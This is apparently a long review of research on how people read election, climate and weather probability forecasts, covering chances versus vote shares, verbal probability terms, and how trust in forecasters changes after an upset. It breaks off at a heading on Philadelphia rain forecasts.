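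People who read that candidate A would get 55% of the vote expected A to get 56.5% on average. People who read that A had an 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Across all versions of the race, people who saw a chance of winning were also more certain about the winner, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference was larger when A was ahead.

Some people had mistaken the chance for a vote share. Among those who saw only a chance, 8.6% expected a vote share within one point of it. But that mistake explains only part of the overestimated margin. If 8.6% of people had answered 87% and everyone else had answered 56.5%, the average would have been only 59.1%. Most of the overestimate probably came from people who knew that the two numbers differ but didn't know how a lead translates into a chance.

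A 55% vote share corresponds to an 87% chance of winning only if polling errors have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the experiment gave readers no way to know this. But no realistic standard deviation would justify their answers. It would have to be 13 points for a candidate with an expected share of 64.6% to have only an 87% chance.

Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, removed the ambiguity by describing a jar of 99 red and green marbles in which every mixture was equally likely. A statistician draws 20 marbles, returning each one before drawing the next. If 13 of the 20 are red, Bayes' rule gives a 91% chance that most of the jar is red, and an expected margin of 27 more red marbles than green. The 197 participants didn't see the samples. For each of four samples, they saw either the chance or the margin, guessed the other, and earned up to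 a dollar for accuracy. Those who saw chances guessed margins that were too wide, and those who saw margins guessed chances that were too low.

### Rounding up or pulling toward 50%

Many writers think people round a high chance up to certainty. Hillary Clinton complained that the percentages "kept being thrown at people" and that nobody could ever count how many had thought the race was already won. Gelman and colleagues suggest that rounding a 70% chance up or down can be easier than forming a clear idea of what it means.

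In the survey experiment, respondents who read that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning estimated that chance at 69.9% on average. Pew Research Center, which ran the panel, acknowledges in its summary that the experiment does not show that forecasts lead voters to overestimate a candidate's chances.

The typical person may not have believed in a 70% chance, even though the average answer was 69.9%. The average would be the same if 54% of people had repeated the 87% and the rest had answered 50%. Something like this may have happened, since 17% of respondents answered 50% for both the vote share and the chance. Others may have lowered the number on purpose. Westwood and colleagues point out that people had just seen most forecasters overstate Clinton's chances during the campaign, so they had reason to discount a confident forecast.

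Distrust cannot explain the exaggerated margins, because Urminsky and colleagues found them even when they asked people only to guess what a website had predicted. The experiment included 1,244 people and ran between August and November 2016, before the upset. Some people saw FiveThirtyEight's estimate of Clinton's chance of winning and guessed the site's forecast of her vote share, while the rest saw the vote-share forecast and guessed the chance.

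Urminsky and colleagues also measured belief through bets. They told 418 people that a few of them would win a $5 bonus, and asked each person in advance how much of it they would bet on an upcoming basketball game. A dollar on the winning team paid $3. One game had a strong favorite, the Oklahoma City Thunder, and participants saw either the team's 91% chance of winning or its predicted 14-point margin. The table gives the difference between the average bets on the Thunder and on their opponents.

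| Measure | After seeing a chance | After seeing a share or margin | Forecast or best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning (Westwood and colleagues) | 69.9% | 59.6% | 87% |
| A's vote share (Westwood and colleagues) | 64.6% | 56.5% | 55% |
| Clinton's chance at FiveThirtyEight (Urminsky and colleagues) | not asked | 59.3% | 74.1% |
| Clinton's vote share at FiveThirtyEight (Urminsky and colleagues) | 60.6% | not asked | 52.5% |
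| Extra money bet on the Thunder (Urminsky and colleagues) | $2.39 | $1.62 | $5.00 |

Whether people seem to round a stated chance up or pull it toward 50% therefore depends largely on what is measured. People who see a high chance seem underconfident when they report a lower one, but the same people seem overconfident when asked about the vote, because they expect a rout. They also give higher certainty scores and bet more than people who saw a margin. That does not show they were overconfident, because the people who saw a margin were much too unsure of the favorite. Betting the whole $5 on the Thunder would have given the highest average winnings, though people may have bet less out of ordinary caution about losing. None of these experiments shows people treating 87% as 100%.

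Gelman and colleagues think vote shares are ultimately the best way to understand the uncertainty in a forecast. Vote shares give readers a better idea of the margin, but a reader who sees a vote share of 55% puts the chance of winning at about 60%, an error of 27 points, compared with 17 for a reader who sees the chance itself. When people saw both numbers, fewer mistook the chance for a vote share (2.1% instead of 8.6%), but their estimates of the chance were shifted further toward 50% than those of people who saw the chance alone.

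Westwood and colleagues doubt that practice or teaching will help much. They think people cope better with a 35% chance of rain because they see so many rain forecasts, although people misread those too. According to Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, people bet more after seeing chances, regardless of how well they knew basketball.

### The voting game

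Westwood and colleagues tested whether a forecast changes what people do by having 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game. Players started with $15. In each round, the computer assigned them to one of two teams and asked whether they planned to vote. It then showed them their team's projected vote share and chance of winning. The computer had drawn these numbers at random, but players believed they came from everyone's stated plans. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

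Players voted less often as the stated chance of winning moved away from 50%. A chance 20 points from even, such as 70%, lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points from even lowered it by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Every player saw both numbers, though, and someone who already knows the chance of winning has little use for the share, so this result is weaker evidence for publishing vote shares than it may seem.

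The players were not calculating their best move. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. The chance is that high only when the teams are almost exactly level, yet many people voted in lopsided rounds. In a follow-up, the researchers told players different group sizes, from about 32 to about 512 members, and this made no difference, although one vote matters far less in a group of 512. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people have a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, and that a forecast far from 50% weakens it. In this game, the forecast clearly affected behavior but did not lead players into a mistake, since those who didn't vote after seeing a lopsided forecast usually saved money.

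### Did forecasts lower turnout in 2016?

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have helped Trump win. The major forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. If the game's results carry over to real elections, they argue, effects of this size could matter in such close states.

This could have lost Clinton the election only if more of her supporters than Trump's stayed home. The game provides no evidence of such an imbalance, since players whose team was ahead were no more likely to skip voting than players whose team was behind. The case for an imbalance rests on the forecasts' liberal audience and on the survey experiment's finding that a stated chance raises readers' certainty most when their own candidate leads.

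Gelman is skeptical for a related reason. In *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), he recalls that people blamed the Democrats' poor results on the West Coast in 1980 on television networks that had called the race for Reagan before the polls closed there. Together, the two complaints would imply that Democrats stay home both when they expect to lose and when they expect to win. Gelman suspects that most people making such arguments are Democrats, who treat their own side's turnout as changeable and the Republicans' as fixed. Westwood and colleagues cite the same early calls as evidence for their view, because researchers generally found that West Coast turnout dropped slightly after them. Both views could be right, because turnout can fall on both sides without changing the winner.

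The survey evidence comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, and covers elections from 1952 to 2016. In 2016, more than 30% of Democrats expected the winner to win "by quite a bit", the highest proportion in any recent close election. Over the whole period, people who expected this were about 2.5% less likely to vote, after Westwood and colleagues adjusted for party, past voting and the actual margin. But for most of those years nobody published daily win probabilities, so the correlation is between turnout and expecting an easy win, whether or not a forecast led people to expect it. In 2016, Clinton also led in the polls, so many of her supporters would have been confident without seeing a forecast.

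Even if the whole correlation is causal, the effect is small. If 30% of Democrats were 2.5 points less likely to vote, Democratic turnout would fall by about three quarters of a point. In a critique of the argument, iMediaEthics discusses an overall turnout loss of 0.4%, which is more than Trump's margin in Michigan but only about half of his margins in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Winning Michigan's 16 electoral votes alone would not have made Clinton president. iMediaEthics adds that the figures come from national samples, so they don't show what voters in those three states were thinking.

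There is stronger evidence that knowing the outcome makes people less likely to vote. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls from the mainland were published. But an exit poll leaves almost no doubt about the winner, while a 71% chance leaves considerable doubt. In field experiments, people who were told by telephone that a race was close were more likely to vote, but postcards with a similar message had no measurable effect.

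Asking people whether they plan to vote has revealed little about how forecasts affect turnout. About 93% of respondents in the survey experiment said they would vote, whatever they had read, which leaves little room to detect a difference. Urminsky and colleagues also found no significant effect on intentions, but with only 226 participants they could easily have missed a small one. Gelman expects any effect to be modest because turnout is fairly stable, and he and his coauthors point out that voting is more an act of civic engagement than a calculated choice. He thinks polls can influence voters in more ways in primaries with many similar candidates.

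Westwood, Grimmer and Knox later wrote of "growing evidence of harm" from forecasts, a passage quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* The evidence that forecasts affected turnout in 2016 still consists of a game and a correlation. A small effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

Confidence in a Clinton victory may have mattered more among officials. Westwood and colleagues note that James Comey, then the FBI director, felt a duty to tell Congress shortly before the election that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails, partly because he was certain she would win. The same confidence reportedly contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. Neither decision can be traced to a particular forecast.

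### Four displays in the 2022 midterms

Experiments with invented races leave out the loyalties that make people care about elections. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues instead built a working forecast site for the 2022 governor elections and studied 1,327 people, almost all from 15 states with uncertain races. In October, the participants answered questions about their emotions and their trust in election forecasts. Before the polls closed, 1,020 of them came back to view their own state's forecast, and 884 returned after the results were in.

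Each participant saw one of four displays, all drawn from the same 20,000 simulated outcomes:

- a single plot of 100 dots, each dot a possible result (for Georgia on October 27, 73 of them had the Republican, Brian Kemp, winning)
- two dot plots, one for each candidate
- two shaded bars showing the range of vote shares each candidate might get
- a one-minute animation, modeled on the television game Plinko, in which balls bounce down through pegs and pile up under the possible results

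Even the dots needed explaining, because 12 of 13 people in earlier interviews had thought a dot or similar mark stood for something real, such as a vote, a district or a poll.

On seven-point scales, a forecast with a Democrat as the favorite raised positive emotions by 0.35 points on average, lowered negative ones by 0.30 and raised surprise by 0.74. With a Republican as the favorite, negative emotions hardly changed. Trust in forecasts rose by 0.50 points when the favorite was a Democrat and by 0.82 when the favorite was a Republican. Part of this increase may come from a change in the question, since people first rated election forecasts in general and later rated the specific forecast they saw. Trust rose further after the election where the favorite won. In Nevada, where the favorite lost, it was slightly lower than it would have been after a correct forecast.

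Yang and colleagues asked people about their plans to vote only after showing them a forecast, so their data can be used to compare the displays but not to tell whether forecasts raise or lower turnout. In the largest difference they highlight, people who saw the shaded bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single dot plot. The researchers made many comparisons, so the largest difference may overstate the typical effect.

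Participants disagreed about how a forecast would affect voting. Before the election, 29% wrote that they would vote regardless or would decide for other reasons. If the forecast showed their candidate ahead, 9% thought it would discourage voting and 7% thought it would encourage it. If their candidate was behind, 6% expected it to discourage voting and 9% expected it to encourage it. Because these reactions could offset each other, a forecast could change many individual decisions and still have little effect on total turnout. The sample was also unusually engaged in politics, with 77% reporting that they voted, compared with 46% of the general public.

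No display was best on every measure, and Yang and colleagues chose not to recommend one. The single dot plot was easy to understand, but it widened the gaps between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust. Showing two dot plots confused more people and seemed to narrow those gaps. The animation left people in the best mood, though 32 of the 278 who saw it before the election described it as unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections. People's prior beliefs influenced their trust more than the design did. Before the election, people most often said they trusted a forecast because it agreed with what they already thought, and about 10% suspected the site of a dishonest motive, such as helping one party.

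### Chances expressed in words

A forecaster can write "likely" or "very unlikely" instead of giving a percentage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives such terms fixed meanings. In its reports "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Words suit experts who disagree or who don't want to imply too much precision. But the psychologist David Budescu warns of an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others use the words as they do.

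Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested the panel's vocabulary for probability on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no guidance, and another could open the official table at any time with a click.

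The table made little difference. For "very likely", only 3% of people without the table and 6% of people with it gave a range entirely above 90%. This test is strict, since an answer of "88% to 98%" would fail it. But about 30% of people gave ranges for "very likely" that were entirely below 90%, and about half gave ranges for "very unlikely" that were entirely above 10%. Some of the sentences were hard to follow, and a hurried reader could easily have answered for the opposite event. The researchers had reworded four of them to balance the terms, which produced statements such as that it is very unlikely heat waves will *not* become more frequent.

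In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people again read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

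Careless answers explain part of this drift. When the right answer lies between 90% and 100%, there is far more room for error below it than above it, so careless answers pull the average down, and near 0% they pull it up for the same reason. But a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 41% has still misunderstood. Anyone who uses the phrase for a 5% chance of a catastrophe, from AI or anything else, may leave some readers thinking the odds are nearly even.

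Printing the number beside the word helps readers more than putting it in a table elsewhere in the document. Some participants in the international study read "very likely (greater than 90%)" in the sentence itself. For the most extreme phrases, this doubled the rate of answers that matched the official meaning. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that readers also distinguished the phrases better and gave narrower ranges, and that speakers of different languages agreed more closely. People can still misread the number, since the people who read that a candidate had an 87% chance also interpreted it as closer to 50%.

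The alternative is to change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed vocabularies this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Budescu says they asked Americans what the four phrases meant in daily life, chose the cutoffs that best matched the answers, and applied them to responses from Australia and Britain. The new definitions fit about 40% of those responses, which is still less than half but better than the 26% that fit the panel's own.

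Budescu recommends both defining the phrases closer to everyday usage and putting a numerical range beside the phrase every time it appears. Writers who are confident enough could then narrow the range, for example to "likely (65%–75%)" where the standard meaning is 60% to 85%. Intelligence analysts face the same problem. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and Wills tested, on 924 people, four ways of combining words and numbers from the US intelligence community's guidelines. They note that people often ignore such guidelines when the numbers are only in a separate table.

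## Experiments on trust in forecasters after the unlikely happens

Journalists attacked FiveThirtyEight's 2016 election forecast as too uncertain before the vote and as wrong afterward. Psychologists have tested both reactions. Some asked whether people think less of an adviser who gives odds instead of a plain answer. Others used a story in which an event the forecaster had called "unlikely" happened, and measured how much trust the forecaster lost.

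### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguished advisers who sound unsure from advisers who say confidently that the outcome is uncertain, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In six of the studies, people predicted the results of professional basketball or baseball games on the day of the game and earned more for correct predictions. They received advice on each game, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets.

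People gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure but", but not to advisers who stated a probability. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the results at length, reports that people rated "a 57% chance" of a Chicago Cubs win above a flat statement that the Cubs would win. The exception was "probably", which people rated below a flat prediction. When people chose between two advisers, 82.4% chose the second if that adviser gave an approximate chance and the first gave a certain answer. Only 16.2% chose the second when the advisers swapped roles.

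People know that either team can win a ball game, so an unqualified prediction may have sounded ignorant, and an exact percentage may have suggested that the adviser had done some analysis. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found much the same for numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to adopt an adviser's estimate over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

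These studies suggest that giving odds does not reduce trust in an adviser before the outcome is known. The blog post's author, who prepares population projections for local councils, had assumed that decision-makers wanted certainty. But people in the sports studies rated the advice before the games ended, so they had not yet seen any of it miss.

### The "unlikely" lava flow

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied what happens next. They gave 291 paid online participants a story about a fictional volcano, Mount Ablon. The volcano is erupting, and a volcanologist gives the chance that lava will travel 3.5 kilometers. Each participant saw one of four versions of the forecast:

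- "unlikely"
- "20% likelihood"
- "unlikely (20% likelihood)"
- "20% likelihood (unlikely)"

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. The average of the two ratings was the expert's credibility score. Participants then learned that the capital city lay 3 kilometers from the volcano and said whether to evacuate it. On the next screen, they learned that the lava had flowed more than 3.5 kilometers. They rated the expert again and rated how correct the prediction had been.

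Before the lava arrived, the wording did not reliably affect the expert's credibility. Afterward the expert lost credibility in all four versions, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Ratings of correctness followed the same pattern, and a second sample of 300 people produced the same results.

Putting the number in brackets after the word did little to protect trust in the forecaster, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone. People rated the forecast as more correct when the number came before the word than when the word appeared alone. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that the order matters, but they report no significant difference between the two mixed versions, so the evidence for putting the number first is indirect.

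Some loss of credibility is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks the expert is equally likely to be well calibrated or to underrate danger, and that if the expert underrates danger, events given a 20% chance happen 40% of the time. The lava's arrival is twice as probable if the expert underrates danger, so the reader should now put the odds at 2 to 1 that the expert does. Losing more trust in the expert who said "unlikely" than in the one who said "20% likelihood" is harder to justify, unless people took "unlikely" to mean much less than 20%.

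Jenkins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people seemed to take "unlikely" to mean "never". Participants saw a chart of possible outcomes and filled in the distance in a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart. They did not do this with numerical probabilities, and they rarely did it when a number came before the word.

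In the second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire, and the expert called its spread "unlikely" or gave the chance as 20% or 10–30%. The expert again lost the most credibility after saying "unlikely", and the range did about as well as the single figure. The third experiment, with 246 people, left out the word and found no significant differences between 20% and ranges of 10–30% and 15–25%. The researchers had expected ranges to protect the expert better, since nobody can give precise odds for a natural hazard. An earlier study of terrorism forecasts had found such a benefit, with people blaming forecasters less for a miss if they had given a range.

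In the third experiment, participants who scored lower on a numeracy test lowered their rating of the expert's credibility by 1.07 points after the fire and 0.62 after the flood, on a five-point scale. They rated the forecast's correctness at 2.82 out of 5, and the more numerate participants rated it at 3.22. Even the more numerate group, then, gave a middling rating to a forecast that had given the event a one-in-five chance. The lower-scoring group included anyone with 8 or fewer correct answers out of 10, and the researchers warn against making much of the gap between the groups until someone repeats the experiment with a more varied sample.

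The wording had no clear effect on what people said they would do. When the volcanologist made the same forecast two years later in the story, participants leaned somewhat further toward evacuation than they had the first time. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, though the evacuation was hypothetical. After the disaster in the flood and fire stories, people were willing to pay an average of about £85 to £190 more to insure their belongings, depending on the group. Although they trusted the expert less, they did not conclude that they could ignore the danger.

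### Forecasts that came out right

In all of those stories, the less likely outcome happened. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people prefer numerical forecasts in general or only forgive them more easily after a miss. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also included forecasts that came out right.

Collins and Mandel asked 258 American and Canadian participants to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a fictional company. The adviser said that the company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. In the story, participants bought the stock after a high forecast and stayed away after a low one. The stock then rose or fell, and participants rated how accurate the forecast had been, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and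 how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel combined these answers into one credibility score. They took no rating before revealing the outcome, because people who have read one sentence from an adviser have little to base it on.

A repeat of the experiment with 601 people used 25% and 75% as the numbers. The table gives the difference in credibility between words and numbers, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

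| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | More credible format | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rose (a miss) | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low | Fell | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High | Rose | Neither | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| High | Fell (a miss) | Neither | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The top row confirms the volcano result with a different story and a different measure of credibility. The row below it complicates the advice Jenkins and colleagues drew from their experiments, to use numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. When a calibrated adviser gives an event a 20% chance, it doesn't happen four times out of five. If we weight the first experiment's differences by how often each case should arise, numbers gain 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.19, from the cases where the event happens, and words gain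 0.8 × 0.80, or 0.64, from the cases where it doesn't. The same calculation for the second experiment, at 25%, gives 0.20 for numbers and 0.35 for words.

By this rough arithmetic, an adviser who cared only about looking credible would say "unlikely". Giving a number makes the adviser look more credible after the rare miss but somewhat less credible the rest of the time. A number could still be a good choice for a public forecaster, because newspapers write about upsets and seldom about unlikely events that didn't happen. Collins and Mandel favor numbers in fields such as intelligence analysis for a different reason, which is that they convey the probability more clearly.

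The outcome mattered much more than the wording. Forecasts that came out right scored about three points higher than misses in both experiments, 6.97 against 3.92 in the first and 5.50 against 2.61 in the second, on scales that span ten points. Part of this gap may come from the story, in which a 20% chance was a reason not to buy. A stock with a 20% chance of a large enough gain can be a good purchase, so people may have blamed the adviser for a decision that the forecast did not determine.

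### Why "unlikely" costs more

Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening ("a chance", "a possibility") or not happening ("a doubt", "an uncertainty").

Teigen invented two economic forecasters to show that the wording of a forecast affects how correct it sounds, apart from the probability it suggests. One says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and the other says it is not quite certain. The second phrase suggests a higher probability, but if the price does reach $20, the first forecaster sounds more correct.

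"Unlikely" suggests that the event won't happen, so the forecaster seems wrong if it does and right if it doesn't. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous because it still mentions a chance of the event, so the forecaster seems less wrong if the event happens and less right if it doesn't. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest that the event will happen, which would explain why the format made no difference at high probabilities. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had already found in the conference paper *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017) that numbers protected credibility only when the stated probability was low.

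In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel tested the role of directionality. Before learning what the stock did, participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. "Unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and "about a 25% chance" did the opposite. Advisers whose forecasts sounded like clear recommendations gained the most credibility when right and lost the most when wrong.

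Participants also translated the words into numbers. Their average for "unlikely" was 48%, another case of people reading a probability phrase as closer to 50% than its author intended. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation that "unlikely" lost more credibility because people took it to mean a very small chance, since their translations should then have been well below 25%. But the answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 27 points), so some people probably did have a very small chance in mind.

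Collins and Mandel also argue that a forecast's objective accuracy hardly affects the forecaster's credibility once the implied recommendation is taken into account. They measured accuracy as the gap between the stated chance and the outcome. But their numerical forecasts were all either 25% or 75%, so the gap showed only whether the outcome judged more likely had happened: it was 0.25 if it had and 0.75 if it hadn't. To find out whether people reward well-judged probabilities, researchers would have to compare forecasts such as 60% and 90% for the same event.

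Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested directionality by pairing phrases that point in opposite directions but stand for similar probabilities. Their 436 participants read an expert's forecast of whether floodwater would travel 7 kilometers. For the low probability, the expert said this was "doubtful" or that there was a "small chance" of it, and the water then traveled that far. For the high probability, the expert said it was "not entirely definite" or that there was a "good chance" of it, and the water then did not travel that far.

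At both ends of the probability scale, people rated the forecast as less correct if the phrase had pointed toward the outcome that did not happen. But the expert's credibility suffered more only at the high end, and the theory is meant to explain the difference between "unlikely" and "20%", which appears at the low end. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" may not point clearly in either direction. The phrases were also not perfectly matched. People in pilot studies took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so a flood that fails to arrive is a somewhat bigger miss for "good chance". Directionality fits the stock-market results better than a general preference for numbers does, but this direct test only partly supports it.

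### Ten elections in twenty minutes

People can't judge a forecaster's record from a single forecast, so *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested 498 people from swing states over ten simulated presidential elections. The researchers balanced the sample between Biden voters, Trump voters and nonvoters. Participants first chose a candidate in an imaginary 2028 contest. In each round, they saw a forecast website, decided whether to pay a small cost to vote, and learned who had won. They then rated the site's accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness and chose which site to use for the next election.

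The sites differed only in how they displayed the forecast. One used a sentence giving each candidate's chances out of 100, and the others used a plot of 100 dots, shaded intervals or the Plinko animation from the governor study. The Democrat's chance of winning ranged from 5% to 94% across the ten elections, and the less likely candidate won two of them. Calibrated forecasts with these odds would produce about 2.5 upsets on average, so the sites performed slightly better than their own odds implied. The researchers chose the simulated results so that the forecasts with the wrong winner were about as close on electoral votes as those with the right one.

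Forecasts that preceded an upset were no worse than the others, so a participant who lost trust after an upset was reacting to who won. Participants were more likely to choose the same display again, and rated it higher, after it had favored the eventual winner. In the first experiment, favoring the winner raised the rating of the shaded intervals by about a third of a point out of seven. Participants also trusted a forecast more when it favored their own candidate, though less consistently.

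The researchers ran the study as three experiments, dropping the less popular displays along the way. These are the shares of participants choosing each display by the last election:

| Participants | Text | Dot plot | Intervals | Plinko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44% | 37% | 18% | not offered |
| 119 | not offered | 66% | not offered | 34% |
| 79 | 56% | 44% | not offered | not offered |

Participants' ratings differed much less than their choices, averaging around 5 out of 7 for every display. The sites offered the same forecasts, so participants had no reason to think one was more accurate than another, except for which display they happened to be using during an upset. When asked how they chose, 22% mentioned accuracy, 19% mentioned being able to understand the site, and others mentioned readability or liking it. Their choices therefore partly reflect how easy each site was to read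 and understand. Participants also had to pick one of the sites, so they could not show distrust by giving up on forecasts altogether. Shaded intervals earned the most trust in the governor study, so the ranking of displays may depend on the setting.

Yang and colleagues also tried two ways to soften the reaction to an upset. There is evidence that people act as if a high chance were closer to certainty than it is, so some sites showed about twice as much spread in the electoral vote as the model predicted, with a note explaining why. This made an 85% chance appear as roughly 70%. The other way was to mark the actual result on the original forecast, for example as one of the hundred dots, so that people could see it had been among the predicted possibilities.

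Neither technique had a clear effect on which site people chose. The extra spread raised ratings of the dot plot by 0.16 points. Marking the result sometimes lowered ratings, perhaps because it reminded people of the apparent mistake. The researchers suggest that participants had little reason to value a good forecast with the wrong winner, since the game rewarded only correct predictions. Forecasters who adopted the extra spread would also publish a probability that differed from their own estimate, a habit Brier designed a score to discourage.

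### A live vote count in 2024

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, studied trust during the 2024 presidential election. They built a website that followed the vote count in seven swing states, using Associated Press results. Some versions also forecast how each candidate's share would move over the following week, with updates as often as every ten minutes. These were forecasts of the vote count, not odds published before election day. The researchers hoped that people who expected the lead to shift would be less likely to mistake a late shift for fraud, as some had in 2020. Of the 795 people they recruited, 308 looked at a state's page during the count and 167 answered a survey.

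On six-point scales, seeing the forecasts may have raised confidence in the vote count by 0.43 points (95% interval −0.03 to 0.90). It lowered belief that there was evidence of fraud by 0.60 points (0.10 to 1.09). Written explanations of why the totals might shift had no detectable effect. Cai and colleagues call these results exploratory, and more than half of the people they recruited never opened a state's page.

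Confidence changed more with how people's own candidate was doing. Between the survey two weeks before the election and the one during the count, it rose by 1.04 points from 3.9 among people who leaned Republican and fell by 0.54 points from 5.3 among people who leaned Democratic. Respondents were rating the election itself, not a forecaster, but the partisan pattern resembles the one in the simulated elections.

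### Paid participants and real reputations

People in these experiments judged forecasters largely by the outcome, even though they had read the odds beforehand. Wording and design changed the size of the reaction but did not remove it. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so within the stories, the choice between words and numbers caused the difference in reactions. Two separate teams found that when an unlikely event happened, people judged forecasters less harshly if they had used numbers instead of words.

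The size of the effect outside the stories is much less certain. Jenkins and colleagues paid participants at most about a dollar for roughly ten minutes. The expert was a stranger with no track record, and participants saw the outcome on the next screen. The public usually knows a forecaster for years and hears about a miss from journalists and rivals. FiveThirtyEight lasted more than eight years after 2016, so a forecaster can survive a famous upset. People who receive repeated warnings also remember a longer series of misses and false alarms than any of these studies could create.

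People on these panels may also judge forecasters less harshly than the public would. Participants in the volcano, flood and fire experiments answered about eight out of ten numeracy questions correctly on average, and in the third experiment the less numerate participants judged the expert more harshly. Paid participants are not always attentive, though. In the simulated elections, 14% to 18% of answers to a simple check question about the winner were wrong.

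Cai and colleagues' interviews with 16 of their participants after the 2024 election give some evidence of how past forecasting errors affect trust. Five interviewees were cautious about all forecasts because earlier ones had been wrong. Some also mentioned that polls can be biased, although the live forecasts did not use polls. Survey participants had rated the live forecasts as fairly trustworthy, between 4.5 and 5 out of 6, but several interviewees had made little use of them. One said the wide ranges early in the evening were "like tossing a coin", which was accurate because the race was still open.

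## How weather services came to publish and check probabilities

Weather forecasters make predictions and see the results far more often than election forecasters do. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. Meteorologists learned to use this daily routine to test their forecasts. They took about sixty years to go from the first trials to including a percentage in every American forecast, and much longer to find out how the public interpreted it.

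### From a five-point scale to a daily percentage

In 1906 W. E. Cooke, a weather forecaster in Australia, proposed attaching a grade from 1 to 5 to each statement in a forecast. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) reprints the scale. A 5 meant almost absolute certainty, a 4 meant that the forecaster might be wrong about one time in ten, and a 3 meant wrong about four times in ten. The lowest grades were for weather that was just possible or barely possible. A forecaster could predict fine weather for a district (5) with a few light showers on the coast (2). Because Cooke gave error rates for the 3s and 4s, anyone who recorded the forecasts and the weather that followed could have checked those grades.

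Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, found that others had discussed parts of the idea of treating uncertainty explicitly before Cooke, whom meteorologists had long believed to be the first to do so. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, the first forecasts that look modern, with a numerical probability for a clearly defined event, may be those that the Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued for the Pecos Valley. C. Hallenbeck described them in 1920.

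Forecasters had a practical reason to want numbers. Stallard complained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some forecasters wrote "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. Still others avoided criticism by flatly predicting rain or no rain when they couldn't know. After Brier published a way to score probabilities in 1950, the number of trials grew. In the mid-1950s, the Travelers Weather Service, a private company, and the Weather Bureau, in selected places, began issuing experimental rain probabilities. The bureau made them part of its forecasts nationwide in 1965, although the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* gives the year as 1966.

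The meteorologist Edward Epstein thought the change should have come much sooner. In a 1966 paper that Wilks quotes, he blamed the delay on doubts about how to interpret the numbers, "especially on the part of the meteorologists who must issue them".

### Two years of rain forecasts in Philadelphia

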